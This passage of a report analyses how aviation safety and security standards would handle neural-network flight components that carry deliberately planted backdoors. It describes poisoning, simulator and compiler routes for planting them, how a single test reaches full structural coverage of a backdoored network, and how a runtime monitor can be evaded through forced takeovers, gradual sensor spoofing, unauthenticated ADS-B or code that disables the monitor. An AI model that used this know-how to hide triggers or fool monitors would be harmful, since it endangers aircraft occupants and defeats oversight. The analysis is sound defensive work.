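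$$\min\Big\{\min_{0\le\theta\le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big),\; h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big)\Big\} \ge 0$$

This formula means that the backup can fly for $T$ seconds without breaking a limit and end in a state where it can stay safe. The network does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee holds whatever backdoor the network contains, but it does depend on an accurate model of the aircraft.

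Researchers disagree about whether engineers must verify the backup in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that relies on a verified backup and another that checks the backup's plan during flight and keeps the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, took the second approach and proved that it prevented collisions among simulated F-16s steered by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Developers have started to train backups too. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies training to the recovery function. Without a check on each plan, a trained backup could bring an embedded flaw into the component that the system relies on for safety.

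### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM has turned this design into a standard, F3269, which NASA says grew out of the agency's research on coordinating several monitors on one small drone. The current edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), replaced the 2017 edition. It is meant mainly for uncrewed aircraft, though it may suit some crewed ones.

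The standard calls the untrusted part the "complex function", which can be a neural network, an off-the-shelf product or a human pilot. Besides the monitor, switch and backup, the standard requires an input manager, which checks sensor data before the trusted parts use them. It also distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the backup takes over. In the drone example, the limit is 500 feet and the threshold is 975 feet. If the drone goes below 500 feet, the runtime assurance system has failed.

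Designers must also work out where the protection applies. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which the monitors can detect misbehaviour and $D_R$ is the set in which the backups can recover, the system covers only

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = D_M \cap D_R$$

and the designer must ensure that nobody uses it elsewhere. ASTM leaves it to the aircraft's safety assessment to decide how rigorously developers must build the trusted parts. It also warns them not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

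One advantage of the standard is that developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. However, a tampered update could also reach the aircraft with less scrutiny, which would leave the monitor as the main protection.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

Engineers working on collision avoidance can use the lookup table as a trusted reference. In an August 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues use it to build a "safety net" that corrects the network's mistakes. A program runs the finished network on every grid point and compares its advisory with the lookup table's. Wherever they differ, the program stores the point and the lookup table's advisory in a correction table. In flight, the system rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point and checks the correction table for that point. It runs the network only if the point isn't listed.

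| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Speed is no obstacle, since an advisory took less than 50 microseconds on average on a workstation processor.

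Like the rounding that Bak and Tran used, this blocks any trigger that lies between grid points, and the comparison would catch a wrong advisory at a grid point. Engineers have to run the comparison on the compiled network so that it also covers anything the compiler added.

The main drawback is lost precision. The HCAS grid has angles 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At long range, rounding can also change the distance by up to 4,000 feet. The original table-based system avoids this by interpolating between grid points. An earlier safety net that Damour and colleagues published in 2021 covers the continuous ranges between grid points, but they verified it for only one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds.

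The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks. Christensen and colleagues compare their safety nets with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs. But a system that answers only at grid points could store the right advisory for each one in a plain table. At one byte per advisory, the table would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both are smaller than the corresponding safety nets, and there would be no network to tamper with. A more compact format could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would shrink the table to about 17 MiB. The networks may be more useful at full scale, where Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points, but they have not built a safety net of that size.

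A safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the original table, so if the table's advisories lead to a collision in some encounter, the corrected network's advisories will too.

### Evidence from flight tests

Runtime assurance has a long record with human pilots. US Air Force F-16s carry a ground-collision system that takes control when a crash is imminent, levels the wings and pulls up. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a more general system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. It blends the pilot's commands with a backup controller's, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit, rather than switching abruptly.

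Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The system kept the aircraft within its altitude and position limits every time, though it briefly exceeded the g-force limits by a fraction of a g. When a pilot kept pushing towards the minimum altitude, the aircraft bobbed up and down. Because the pilots were trying to defeat the system, these flights are probably the best available evidence of how a monitor would handle a hostile network, but a person is slower than a network and can't search for the monitor's weak points as thoroughly.

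The closest test with a learned component was in Washington State in 2021, on a full-size Cessna Caravan. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes its collision-avoidance network, which Boeing trained by reinforcement learning. The network proposes a route of 20 waypoints instead of moving the controls, so a monitor can inspect the whole plan before the aircraft follows it. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues consider the remaining 2% too many failures for the network to fly without a safety layer.

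Collins supplied that layer. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) describes how the network and a backup planner each propose a route, and the monitor predicts both aircraft's paths, assesses the two routes and selects one. Cofer also lists a scenario with an intentionally defective network but does not specify whether it was flown or simulated. A separate formal analysis found that Boeing's collision-avoidance network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which is the kind of error the monitor is meant to catch.

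Other tests support parts of the case. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in which small drones stood in for spacecraft and runtime assurance limited the position and speed that their networks could command. In a taxiing demonstration by Assured Autonomy, a project partly funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, a monitor intervened when a learned component had a simulated defect. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports that learned agents flew the XQ-58A, a large military drone, in July 2023. That flight shows that networks can control such an aircraft, but not that a monitor can contain a network that behaves unsafely.

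None of these tests used a network with a hidden backdoor that the monitor's developers didn't know about.

### The argument for a lower assurance level

Suppose a network guides an aircraft, and flying into the ground would be catastrophic. On its own, the network would have to meet level A. If a monitor and backup, both developed to level A, stop every dangerous descent, a network failure would instead cause an unplanned climb, which might be only a minor or major failure. Developers could then argue for building the network to level D or C.

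ARP4754A already allows a version of this. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail, developers can build one to level A and the other to a lower level, though not below C. The lower-level part could then be a learned component, which EASA will not at first accept at level A or B.

*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), written for NASA, uses a hypothetical electric aircraft that takes off vertically to examine whether runtime assurance could replace some conventional development assurance. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes a stronger claim, that the network may still behave unexpectedly but the architecture ensures that this doesn't affect safety.

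The argument is persuasive if the monitor catches every dangerous command and the backup can recover the aircraft. A short, readable program that checks altitude and descent rate is much easier to verify than a network, and it works the same way whether a dangerous command comes from a bug or a backdoor. But a lower assurance level means fewer checks on the network, which would probably make a backdoor easier to plant, so the monitor has to be good enough to make up for that.

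### Two channels with the same flaw

The argument also depends on the two parts failing independently. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion, well within the limit for catastrophic failures. But if a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the chance becomes roughly

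$$P \approx p^2 + \beta p$$

where $p$ is the chance that one channel fails. If just 1% of failures are shared, $P$ is about $10^{-7}$, a thousand times worse. To stay below $10^{-9}$, no more than about one failure in 11,000 can be shared.

If both channels run the same backdoored weights, any trigger that makes one fail also makes the other fail, so the second channel adds no protection against the backdoor. Two networks with different weights may not be independent either, because both could have learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned data or received it from the same compiler.

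A conventional monitor avoids most of these problems if it uses different tools and the network can't interfere with it. If malicious code from the network's supply chain runs on the same computer, it might disable the monitor before triggering the backdoor. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) addresses this on a drone by isolating the untrusted software in a container, so that an attack on that software doesn't stop the safety controller.

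Even channels with nothing in common can fail together if someone attacks both. For example, an attacker could trigger the network's backdoor while jamming a sensor that the monitor uses. Engineers can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate the chance of a joint failure in that case, because the attacker chooses when each channel fails.

### Ways to get past a monitor

A network can do harm without crossing any limit that the monitor checks. A monitor that only enforces a minimum altitude won't stop the aircraft from turning towards another one. Something similar happened by accident on the X-62. Singletary and colleagues report that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests because the system had no limits on its pitch or angle of attack. Engineers can add more limits, but they have to think of each danger first. Tighter limits also restrict what the network can usefully do and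 make the backup take over more often.

An attacker could exploit the backup controller's takeovers. A backdoored network might steer towards a limit to make the monitor intervene, or someone could fly a drone close enough to set off a collision monitor. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the original Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. One trigger would therefore disable the network for the rest of the flight. Returning control to the network avoids this, but gives a backdoored network another chance to misbehave.

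ASTM asks designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between controllers. But a false alarm rate measured in normal flying, like a failure rate, doesn't describe what an attacker can cause. Designers can protect the aircraft better with a backup that can complete the flight safely and a limit on how often the network can regain control. An attack would then reduce performance somewhat but wouldn't endanger the aircraft.

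False sensor data are a more serious problem. If the altimeter in the drone example reads 400 feet too high, the monitor switches to the backup at an indicated 850 feet, when the drone is really at 450. The drone is already below its limit, and the pull-up ends at 150 feet, even though the monitor and the backup have both worked as designed.

The input manager in F3269 is meant to catch such errors by comparing independent measurements with each other and with how the aircraft can physically move. The standard also allows several monitors that use different methods and inputs. A sudden 400-foot jump would be easy to catch, but an attacker who shifts a reading gradually might stay within the tolerances. In the Boeing and Collins demonstration, the intruder's position came from ADS-B, which aircraft broadcast by radio without authentication, so a false broadcast could mislead both the network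 and the monitor. A separate sensor, such as radar, would help, but it adds weight and cost.

Vision is the hardest function to monitor. An altitude monitor can compare a number with a limit, but no short program can confirm that an image contains no aircraft. Cofer ranks perception among the functions that are hardest to verify. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports about 80 hours of flight tests of a camera-based collision-avoidance system, with results similar to those in simulation. These tests are useful evidence about ordinary performance, but a safety layer that acts on the camera's detections can't steer around an aircraft that the network fails to detect.

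Engineers can sometimes check the aircraft's movement instead of the camera image. If a network uses a camera to follow a taxiway, a monitor can use satellite positioning to check that the aircraft stays near the centre line. For detecting traffic without a transponder, the backup choices are radar, a second vision system with different training data and tools, or a pilot who keeps looking out of the window. If the network only adds alerts to what the pilot can see, a missed aircraft leaves the pilot no worse off than without the network, unless the pilot has come to rely on the alerts.

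## How safety assurance standards apply to learned components

Monitors and backups limit the harm a flawed network can do to an aircraft, but regulators also want evidence about the network itself. DO-178C specifies the evidence required for conventional software. For learned components, EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International are drafting a new standard, while EASA and the FAA are developing separate approaches. All of this work is aimed at unintentional errors. Checks designed for such errors can still expose a deliberately planted flaw, but some are much more likely to do so than others.

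### Where DO-178C breaks down

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains where training breaks DO-178C's chain from requirements to code. Developers can still write the general requirements, but they can't derive the detailed ones from them, because the trained network takes the place of the detailed requirements. They can trace the code that runs the network only as far as the weights.

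A backdoor in the weights therefore counts as part of the requirements. Reviewers who compare the code with the weights will only confirm that the aircraft computer reproduces the hidden behaviour exactly.

Treating the weights as data doesn't solve the problem. When a program reads a data file, such as a list of engine limits, DO-178C requires developers to verify that every entry has the correct value. They can't do this for weights, because there is nowhere to look up the correct value of a weight as there is for an engine's temperature limit.

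The ACAS Xu prototype preserves more of the traceability from requirements to code than most neural networks would, because the lookup table it approximates can serve as a detailed requirement. A camera network has only general requirements, such as the distance at which it must detect a light aircraft.

DO-178C also relies on people reviewing the requirements, design, code and tests. For a neural network, reviewers can still read the training program and compare the network's layers with the approved design, but they can't spot an altered weight.

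Requirements-based testing works because ordinary code treats large groups of inputs alike. In the earlier example of a landing-gear warning that must sound below 500 feet, the code contains one comparison with 500. If the warning sounds at 490 feet, it will almost certainly sound at 300 feet too, so a tester needs only a few values on each side of the boundary. A network contains no such comparison, so it could be right at 490 and 300 feet but wrong at 412. A tester would find a backdoor at 412 feet only by happening to try that altitude.

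### Full coverage from a single test

Structural coverage is supposed to reveal what the tests have missed. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false, and at level A, developers must also show that each condition within a decision can affect the result by itself. Level D has no structural coverage requirement.

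Apart from the final layer, which has no cut-off, a program that runs a ReLU network needs little more than this:

```
for each layer
    for each node in the layer
        total = bias + sum of (weight × input)
        if total is negative
            total = 0
```

A single input executes every line of code if at least one node has a negative total. If another node has a positive total, the same input also exercises both outcomes of the decision that depends on the total's sign. That decision contains only one condition, so level A requires no further coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore warn that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

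The two-node network from the section on formal verification shows how little this proves. It computes

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

which is the distance of $x$ from zero. A test with $x = 0.5$ gives the right answer, 0.5, and covers the whole program. Now suppose someone changes the weight in the second node from −1 to −3. The same test still gives 0.5 with full coverage, but for $x = -0.5$ the network now outputs 1.5 instead of 0.5. In ordinary code, the saboteur would need an extra line to triple the answer for negative inputs. The test would never run that line, and the developers would have to explain why it was there.

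Developers could instead count nodes and require the tests to switch each one both on and off. That would catch the altered weight in this example, because it would force a test with a negative input. But the 300 nodes in an ACAS Xu network have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, and a backdoor can respond to a rare combination that the tests miss, even if they have switched every node both on and off.

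### What still works for the code that runs the model

DO-178C still suits the program around the weights. The FAA expects developers to apply conventional methods to the hardware and software that run a network, and to start tracing from the network's definition. A programmer can trace each line of the program above to the description of a layer, and a tester can check its results against hand calculations. Timing is easier to establish than for much other software because a simple network does nearly the same arithmetic for every input.

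Developers must also test how the program handles invalid inputs and control which version of each file is installed on the aircraft. These checks would probably expose a malicious instruction in the program, as they would in any other avionics software. They can also show that the installed weights are the approved ones, but they can't show that the approved weights are sound.

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee, which documented these gaps in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional methods can't provide enough confidence by themselves. It has been writing a standard to fill the gap.

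### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

SAE calls the standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The slide set *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) summarises the standard's seventh draft.

The draft's central concept is the machine-learning constituent, which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Developers assure the constituent as a single unit. In a traffic detector, it might include the detection network and the code that crops and resizes each camera image. Including the resizing code is sensible because a fault in it could make the detector miss an aircraft, just as a bad weight could. A constituent can consist of several pieces of software and hardware, or be part of a single piece that also contains ordinary code.

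In outline, the life cycle works as follows:

1. Engineers assess what would happen if the function failed, and assign a level.
2. They write requirements for the constituent's performance and for the quality of its data.
3. Developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it.
4. Programmers implement the model in software or hardware under the existing standards, such as DO-178C.
5. Engineers integrate the constituent into the aircraft system and test it there.

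Much of the draft's new material concerns the second and third steps. The first edition covers only supervised learning, only models that don't change in service, and only functions up to level C. It leaves out human factors and information security.

According to the slides, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Accepting some accidental errors is reasonable, since no large network is perfect, but a planted flaw can go unnoticed among them. If a detector is allowed to miss 2% of aircraft and misses 1.9% in testing, it passes, and the developers may have little reason to ask whether some of those misses have a common cause. They would be more likely to find a backdoor if they were required to investigate the failures as well as count them.

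The slides also describe treating the supporting hardware, including sensors and graphics processors, as "random hardware". This approach suits ordinary breakdowns, but not the deliberate disturbances that Hommes and colleagues used to activate their backdoors.

### Nothing above level C

The table applies the draft's limits to functions discussed earlier. Several of the levels are estimates, because nobody has put those functions through certification.

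| Function | Likely level | Would the draft cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collins altitude adviser | D | Yes, if its training was supervised |
| PilotEye traffic detection | C | Yes |
| ACAS Xu prototype networks | A or B | No, because of the level |
| Boeing's collision-avoidance network | A or B without a safety layer | No, because it used reinforcement learning, and probably because of the level |
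| Inner-loop control on an airliner | A or B | No, because of the level |
| Inner-loop control on a small drone | Perhaps D | Only if its training was supervised |

The draft therefore offers no direct way to get approval for a flight-control network whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Developers can leave the network out, restrict it to advice that the pilot can safely ignore, or add an independent monitor and backup to justify a lower assurance level. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA won't reduce the level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system, so the case for a lower level has to rest on the monitor.

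The ceiling helps security in the short term by keeping networks that nobody can fully inspect out of the positions where a backdoor could do the most damage. However, it also means the first approved networks will get the lighter checks of levels C and D.

Small drones are an exception, because the FAA roadmap suggests that level D may be appropriate for their systems even if a failure could lead to loss of control. Neural networks could therefore be used in the inner control loop of small drones before other aircraft, with relatively little scrutiny. The loss of one small drone may do limited harm, but an operator with hundreds of identical drones would have the same flaw in all of them.

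### An unfinished standard

The committee has repeatedly needed more time. A February report in SAE Update (2024) described the committee's draft as close to balloting, but SAE's first ballot did not end until 7 April 2025. It brought in about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then opened a 45-day public consultation on 1 August. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

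ED-324 missed its June date. In October 2026 EUROCAE still listed it as a draft due by 31 December, and it is unclear whether the second ballot took place. EUROCAE also listed a report on reinforcement learning and a collection of worked examples, both due in June 2027. The committee had originally planned to publish the worked examples in the second quarter of 2026. They could matter a great deal, because developers and auditors will need to agree on what counts as enough data or testing.

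### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

While the committee works, EASA has published its expectations in a series of concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that share tasks with them. It isn't binding, but EASA draws on it when setting conditions for individual projects.

Learning assurance, the core of these papers, requires the applicant to show that it has found and corrected errors in the training process and that the finished component performs well enough on inputs that were not used in training. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The table lists the main steps as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them.

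| Step | Evidence EASA expects | Would it expose a planted flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the component must do, and its operational design domain | Unlikely, though rejecting inputs outside the domain would block some triggers |
| Data | Complete, accurate and correctly labelled examples that represent the domain | Possibly, if someone inspects a poisoned example |
| Training | A record of how each version came from its data and settings | Not by itself, but it lets others repeat the training |
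| Testing the model | Performance, generalisation and robustness on separate data | Unlikely, unless the trigger is common |
| Conversion for the aircraft | Evidence that the changes haven't degraded the model | Only if they affect the inputs tested |
| Explanation | Information on how the model reaches its outputs | Possibly, if engineers examine an input with the trigger |
| Recording in service | Data for monitoring and accident investigation | Usually only after an attack |

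The data checks are the most promising. An inspector looking for careless labelling will also reject a photograph of an aircraft that was deliberately marked "empty sky". But this only works if the inspector sees the photograph, and some attacks leave every label correct. The checks are better at preventing accidental flaws. A developer who must show that the images represent the whole operational design domain should notice a gap such as the missing images of white gliders over snow.

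Generalisation means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data, and EASA expects applicants to put a number on it. Suppose a tester runs the finished network on $n$ randomly chosen examples that played no part in its training, and measures an error rate $\hat e$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e \le \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

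If a component gets 1% of 100,000 test images wrong, its true error rate is at most about 1.39%, with 95% confidence. A backdoor that affects one natural image in a million would add 0.0001 percentage points to that rate, and there is about a 90% chance that none of the test images would trigger it. The 1.39% bound also assumes that future images come from the same source as the test images, which is no longer true if an attacker sticks a printed pattern on a runway sign.

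Robustness tests have a slightly better chance of finding a hidden trigger. Testers alter inputs slightly, add noise, or simulate bad weather, and check that the output stays sensible. An altered input might land in a trigger region and cause a jump in the output that would be hard to dismiss. This could well happen in a network with five inputs if testers run many tests, but when the input is an image with thousands of pixels, random noise is very unlikely to produce a particular trigger pattern.

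Testing on separate data can conceal a backdoor if the same supplier provides both the training and test data. In both sets, someone could mislabel images of aircraft that carry a certain marking. The network would then miss those aircraft, and the test would count each miss as correct. To guard against sabotage, the people who collect and label the test data need to be different from those who prepared the training data.

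EASA's approach to training tools is also better suited to catching accidental errors than sabotage. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must qualify the training software if they claim credit for the training process, but EASA prefers them to focus on the frozen model. Assurance therefore depends mostly on inspecting that model, where a well-made backdoor is hardest to find.

Explanation methods might occasionally help engineers find flaws. One common method produces a heat map of the pixels that most influenced an answer. If a detector reports empty sky and the map highlights a small sticker instead of the approaching aircraft, an engineer would have good reason to investigate. On images without the sticker, the map would probably look normal.

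### The 2025 rule proposal and the third concept paper

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the first formal step towards making its approach binding. EASA issues these notices to invite comment on draft rules. It presents this one as a response to the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 108 concerns how the Act's requirements apply to aviation. The proposal sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will connect them to the existing rules for particular areas of aviation.

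Under the proposal, the depth of evidence required depends on how much authority the system has and how serious its failures would be. Organisations must keep training and test sets independent, be able to trace their data, and watch for unexpected behaviour once the system is in service. The system may not learn in operation, so any retrained model must go through a documented change process.

Freezing the model's weights also helps protect against tampering. A model that kept learning in flight could pick up a backdoor from inputs an attacker fed it. Each aircraft would also have different weights, so inspectors could not detect tampering by checking that the weights match. With frozen weights, an attacker has to get any change through an approval process that leaves a record.

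EASA released the proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, and the comment period ended on 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which draws conclusions from explicit facts and logic) and advanced automation, in which a person might supervise remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). Many experimental flight controllers use reinforcement learning, so this issue is the more relevant one for the inner loop. The first edition of ED-324 won't cover reinforcement learning.

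In reinforcement learning, no one labels the right action for each situation, so an auditor has to examine the simulator and the rewards instead. Rathbun and colleagues planted a backdoor through the simulator even though the victim kept the reward calculation private, so checking only the rewards would not be enough.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes two further ideas. One is to use the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Since engineers can't show which requirement produced an output, they show that the output arose in conditions the system was designed for. This gives no protection against a backdoor whose trigger is inside the domain, such as a particular runway in clear weather.

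The other idea is credit for net safety benefit. If an applicant shows that a system makes flying safer overall, an EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step, though never where a failure would be catastrophic, and not below a fixed minimum. It makes sense not to delay a system that would save lives, but the case for a benefit is likely to depend on average performance, which a backdoor barely affects. A backdoored network could therefore qualify for the reduction as easily as a clean one and then undergo fewer checks. EASA could avoid this by keeping the checks on data and tools at the original level.

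### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA starts from individual projects instead of a general framework. In its roadmap, it considers the existing regulations adequate for learned components because they already require that equipment do its job and that its failures be acceptably unlikely or harmless. It considers the detailed software and hardware guidance under those regulations inadequate. Companies and the FAA use issue papers to fill the gaps in that guidance, starting with functions whose failure would be minor.

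Under the agreement on its altitude adviser, for example, Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of how it collected the data and trained the network, and test results. The account of the training would help an investigator who already suspected tampering. The test results would provide little evidence about whether the network had a rare trigger, but that risk is probably tolerable for an altitude adviser at level D.

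In failure analysis, engineers list the ways a part could go wrong and work out the effects. The roadmap says that a learned component's abnormal behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". It suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by more tests of the whole system and aircraft. Stress tests use stranger inputs than ordinary tests, so they are slightly more likely to set off a backdoor. They are much better at finding accidental weaknesses, which tend to cluster around extreme or unusual conditions. A saboteur can make the trigger a combination of ordinary conditions that testers have no special reason to try together.

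Each retrained version needs assurance again before it flies, which slows down the repair of a flaw that someone has already found.

The FAA has published less since the roadmap. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that the agency expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024 that would require applicants to disclose any use of AI early in a project. It is unclear whether the FAA issued the statement. In June 2026 the US transport department's online library added *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. The research behind it ended in September 2024, so the recommendation may reflect the state of the field at that time more than the FAA's current plans.

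Under a general framework like EASA's, developers know the requirements in advance, and similar products must meet the same ones. The FAA's method lets specialists examine one network closely, and if the network is small enough, they could ask for a formal proof or a repeat of the training. Whether they ask depends on the people involved. The FAA's issue papers are also often confidential, so other companies can't easily learn from them.

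The comparable document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes it as covering safety over the whole life cycle of an AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, and doesn't appear to set a ceiling like aviation's level C. Cars that steer using neural networks already drive on public roads. Cars and aircraft differ here partly because a car can often stop when something goes wrong, while an aircraft has to keep flying. ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors and malfunctions and leaves attacks to separate cybersecurity standards, so its checks on data and testing would also find a backdoor mainly by luck.

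### What EASA, industry and pilots want

EASA holds that it can allow learned components now if it limits how critical they are and forbids learning in service. It has said it will revisit the limits as methods improve. Safety standards alone are unlikely to justify a higher criticality limit for functions an attacker might target, because evidence of good performance doesn't rule out a backdoor.

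Companies have an interest in a path to approval that doesn't require them to explain every weight. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker named Ford argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it is a neural network or conventional software. This is persuasive for accidental errors, since being able to read the code does not in itself make passengers safer. The argument is weaker for sabotage, because a backdoor is designed to look right whenever anyone checks the system's behaviour, and readable code gives reviewers a second way to find it.

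The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, takes nearly the opposite view. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, its joint paper with the international pilots' federation IFALPA, calls for AI to meet the same standard as any other aircraft system. The two groups consider "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach a decision. They also name data poisoning and backdoors from the supply chain as risks, and ask for secure training and updates and for a pilot to always be able to override the system.

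The pilots have identified the right problem, but their condition is too strict if taken literally. It would exclude even the ACAS Xu networks, although verifiers can prove a lot about them. An override is also little help in the inner loop, where a pilot can't react in time. A more workable rule for critical functions would accept a proof of the network's behavior over the relevant inputs in place of an explanation of its weights. That rule could suit small networks with a few physical inputs, but it would exclude most camera networks for now.

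## How aviation security rules apply to learned components

Aviation's security rules, which cover deliberate attacks, are separate from its safety standards. Regulators wrote most of these rules to keep intruders out of aircraft systems, starting with the Boeing 787, as aircraft became more connected to outside networks. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a learned component doesn't have to break into the aircraft, because the manufacturer installs the backdoor with the component. It is therefore debatable whether the security rules cover such backdoors.

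### The airworthiness security process

RTCA and EUROCAE jointly publish the two main documents. DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) specifies what a developer must do, and DO-356A (ED-203A) provides methods for doing it. In outline, the process works as follows:

1. Engineers list what they need to protect and every connection through which someone could interfere with it.
2. They identify threat conditions, which are the effects an attack could have on the aircraft, and rate the severity of each.
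3. They work out how an attacker could cause each threat condition and how likely the attack is to succeed.
4. If the risk is too high, they add protections and assign a security assurance level (SAL), which determines how rigorously they must develop and check those protections.
5. They verify that the protections work, using analysis, security testing and reviews.
6. They write the instructions that operators need to keep the protections working.

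Blecken, Hintze and God (2024) explain in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* that developers must consider security before detailed design begins. For a learned component, that should mean before anyone collects the training data.

The highest level, SAL 3, is for protections against the most severe threat conditions. It can apply even in equipment with a low development assurance level, which matters for learned components because the first ones will be at level C or D. For example, a level D altitude adviser might share a data link with the autopilot. A failure of the adviser is minor, but an attacker who took it over might be able to reach the autopilot, so the barrier between them needs a high SAL. According to minutes from RTCA (2025), the FAA wants applicants in this position to explain how they will stop an attacker from bypassing the barrier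 or spreading to the rest of the aircraft.

The likelihood of an attack is the hardest part of the risk to rate, because attackers' abilities change. Minutes from RTCA (2026) describe a draft method for airlines that bases likelihood only on an attacker's present capability. This is reasonable for an airline that repeats the assessment every six months, but less so for a manufacturer, because a neural network could stay in service for decades after certification.

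The newer edition of DO-326A is EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), known as ED-202B, which replaced ED-202A in October 2024. It improves the guidance on judging how a change affects security and adds a questionnaire to help. DO-356A is still current, but according to minutes from RTCA (2025), the committee dropped a minor revision in favour of a full Revision B. In the meantime, EUROCAE has published ER-042, which answers common questions about the methods (Papageorgiou, 2026, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*).

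### The rules in Europe and the United States

In Europe, the process has been mandatory in practice for new large aeroplanes since 2020, when EASA introduced CS 25.1319. This rule requires applicants to protect the aircraft's systems from "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" that could affect safety, by identifying, assessing and mitigating the risks. EASA's guidance document AMC 20-42, which describes an accepted way to comply, still recognised the older "A" editions of the standards in July 2026. EASA has been preparing an update that recognises ED-202B, but had no release date for it in September 2025.

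EASA made similar changes for small aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. In June 2025 it was also developing security guidance for drones, which is relevant to ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft.

In the United States, the FAA has relied on special conditions for individual projects, issuing 68 on cybersecurity from 2013 to 2022. In August 2024 it proposed a general rule, 14 CFR 25.1319, in *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). The rule would be much the same in substance as the special conditions and would bring US requirements into line with Europe's. The proposal covers large aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but not small aeroplanes or helicopters, for which the FAA considers its existing rules sufficient.

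The final rule has been delayed. FAA officials told the security committee in June 2025 that it would come out in January 2026. In September they said March, and in December they said late in the first quarter, citing a government shutdown. On 1 June 2026 the agency was still issuing special conditions. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757, describes the existing regulations as inadequate for the new network connections. This suggests that the rule was not yet in force, but Honeywell applied in March 2025, and an applicant normally has to meet the rules in force when it applies. It is unclear whether the FAA has issued the rule since. Brazil's regulator is waiting for it before deciding whether to replace its own special conditions.

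### Does a supplier's backdoor count?

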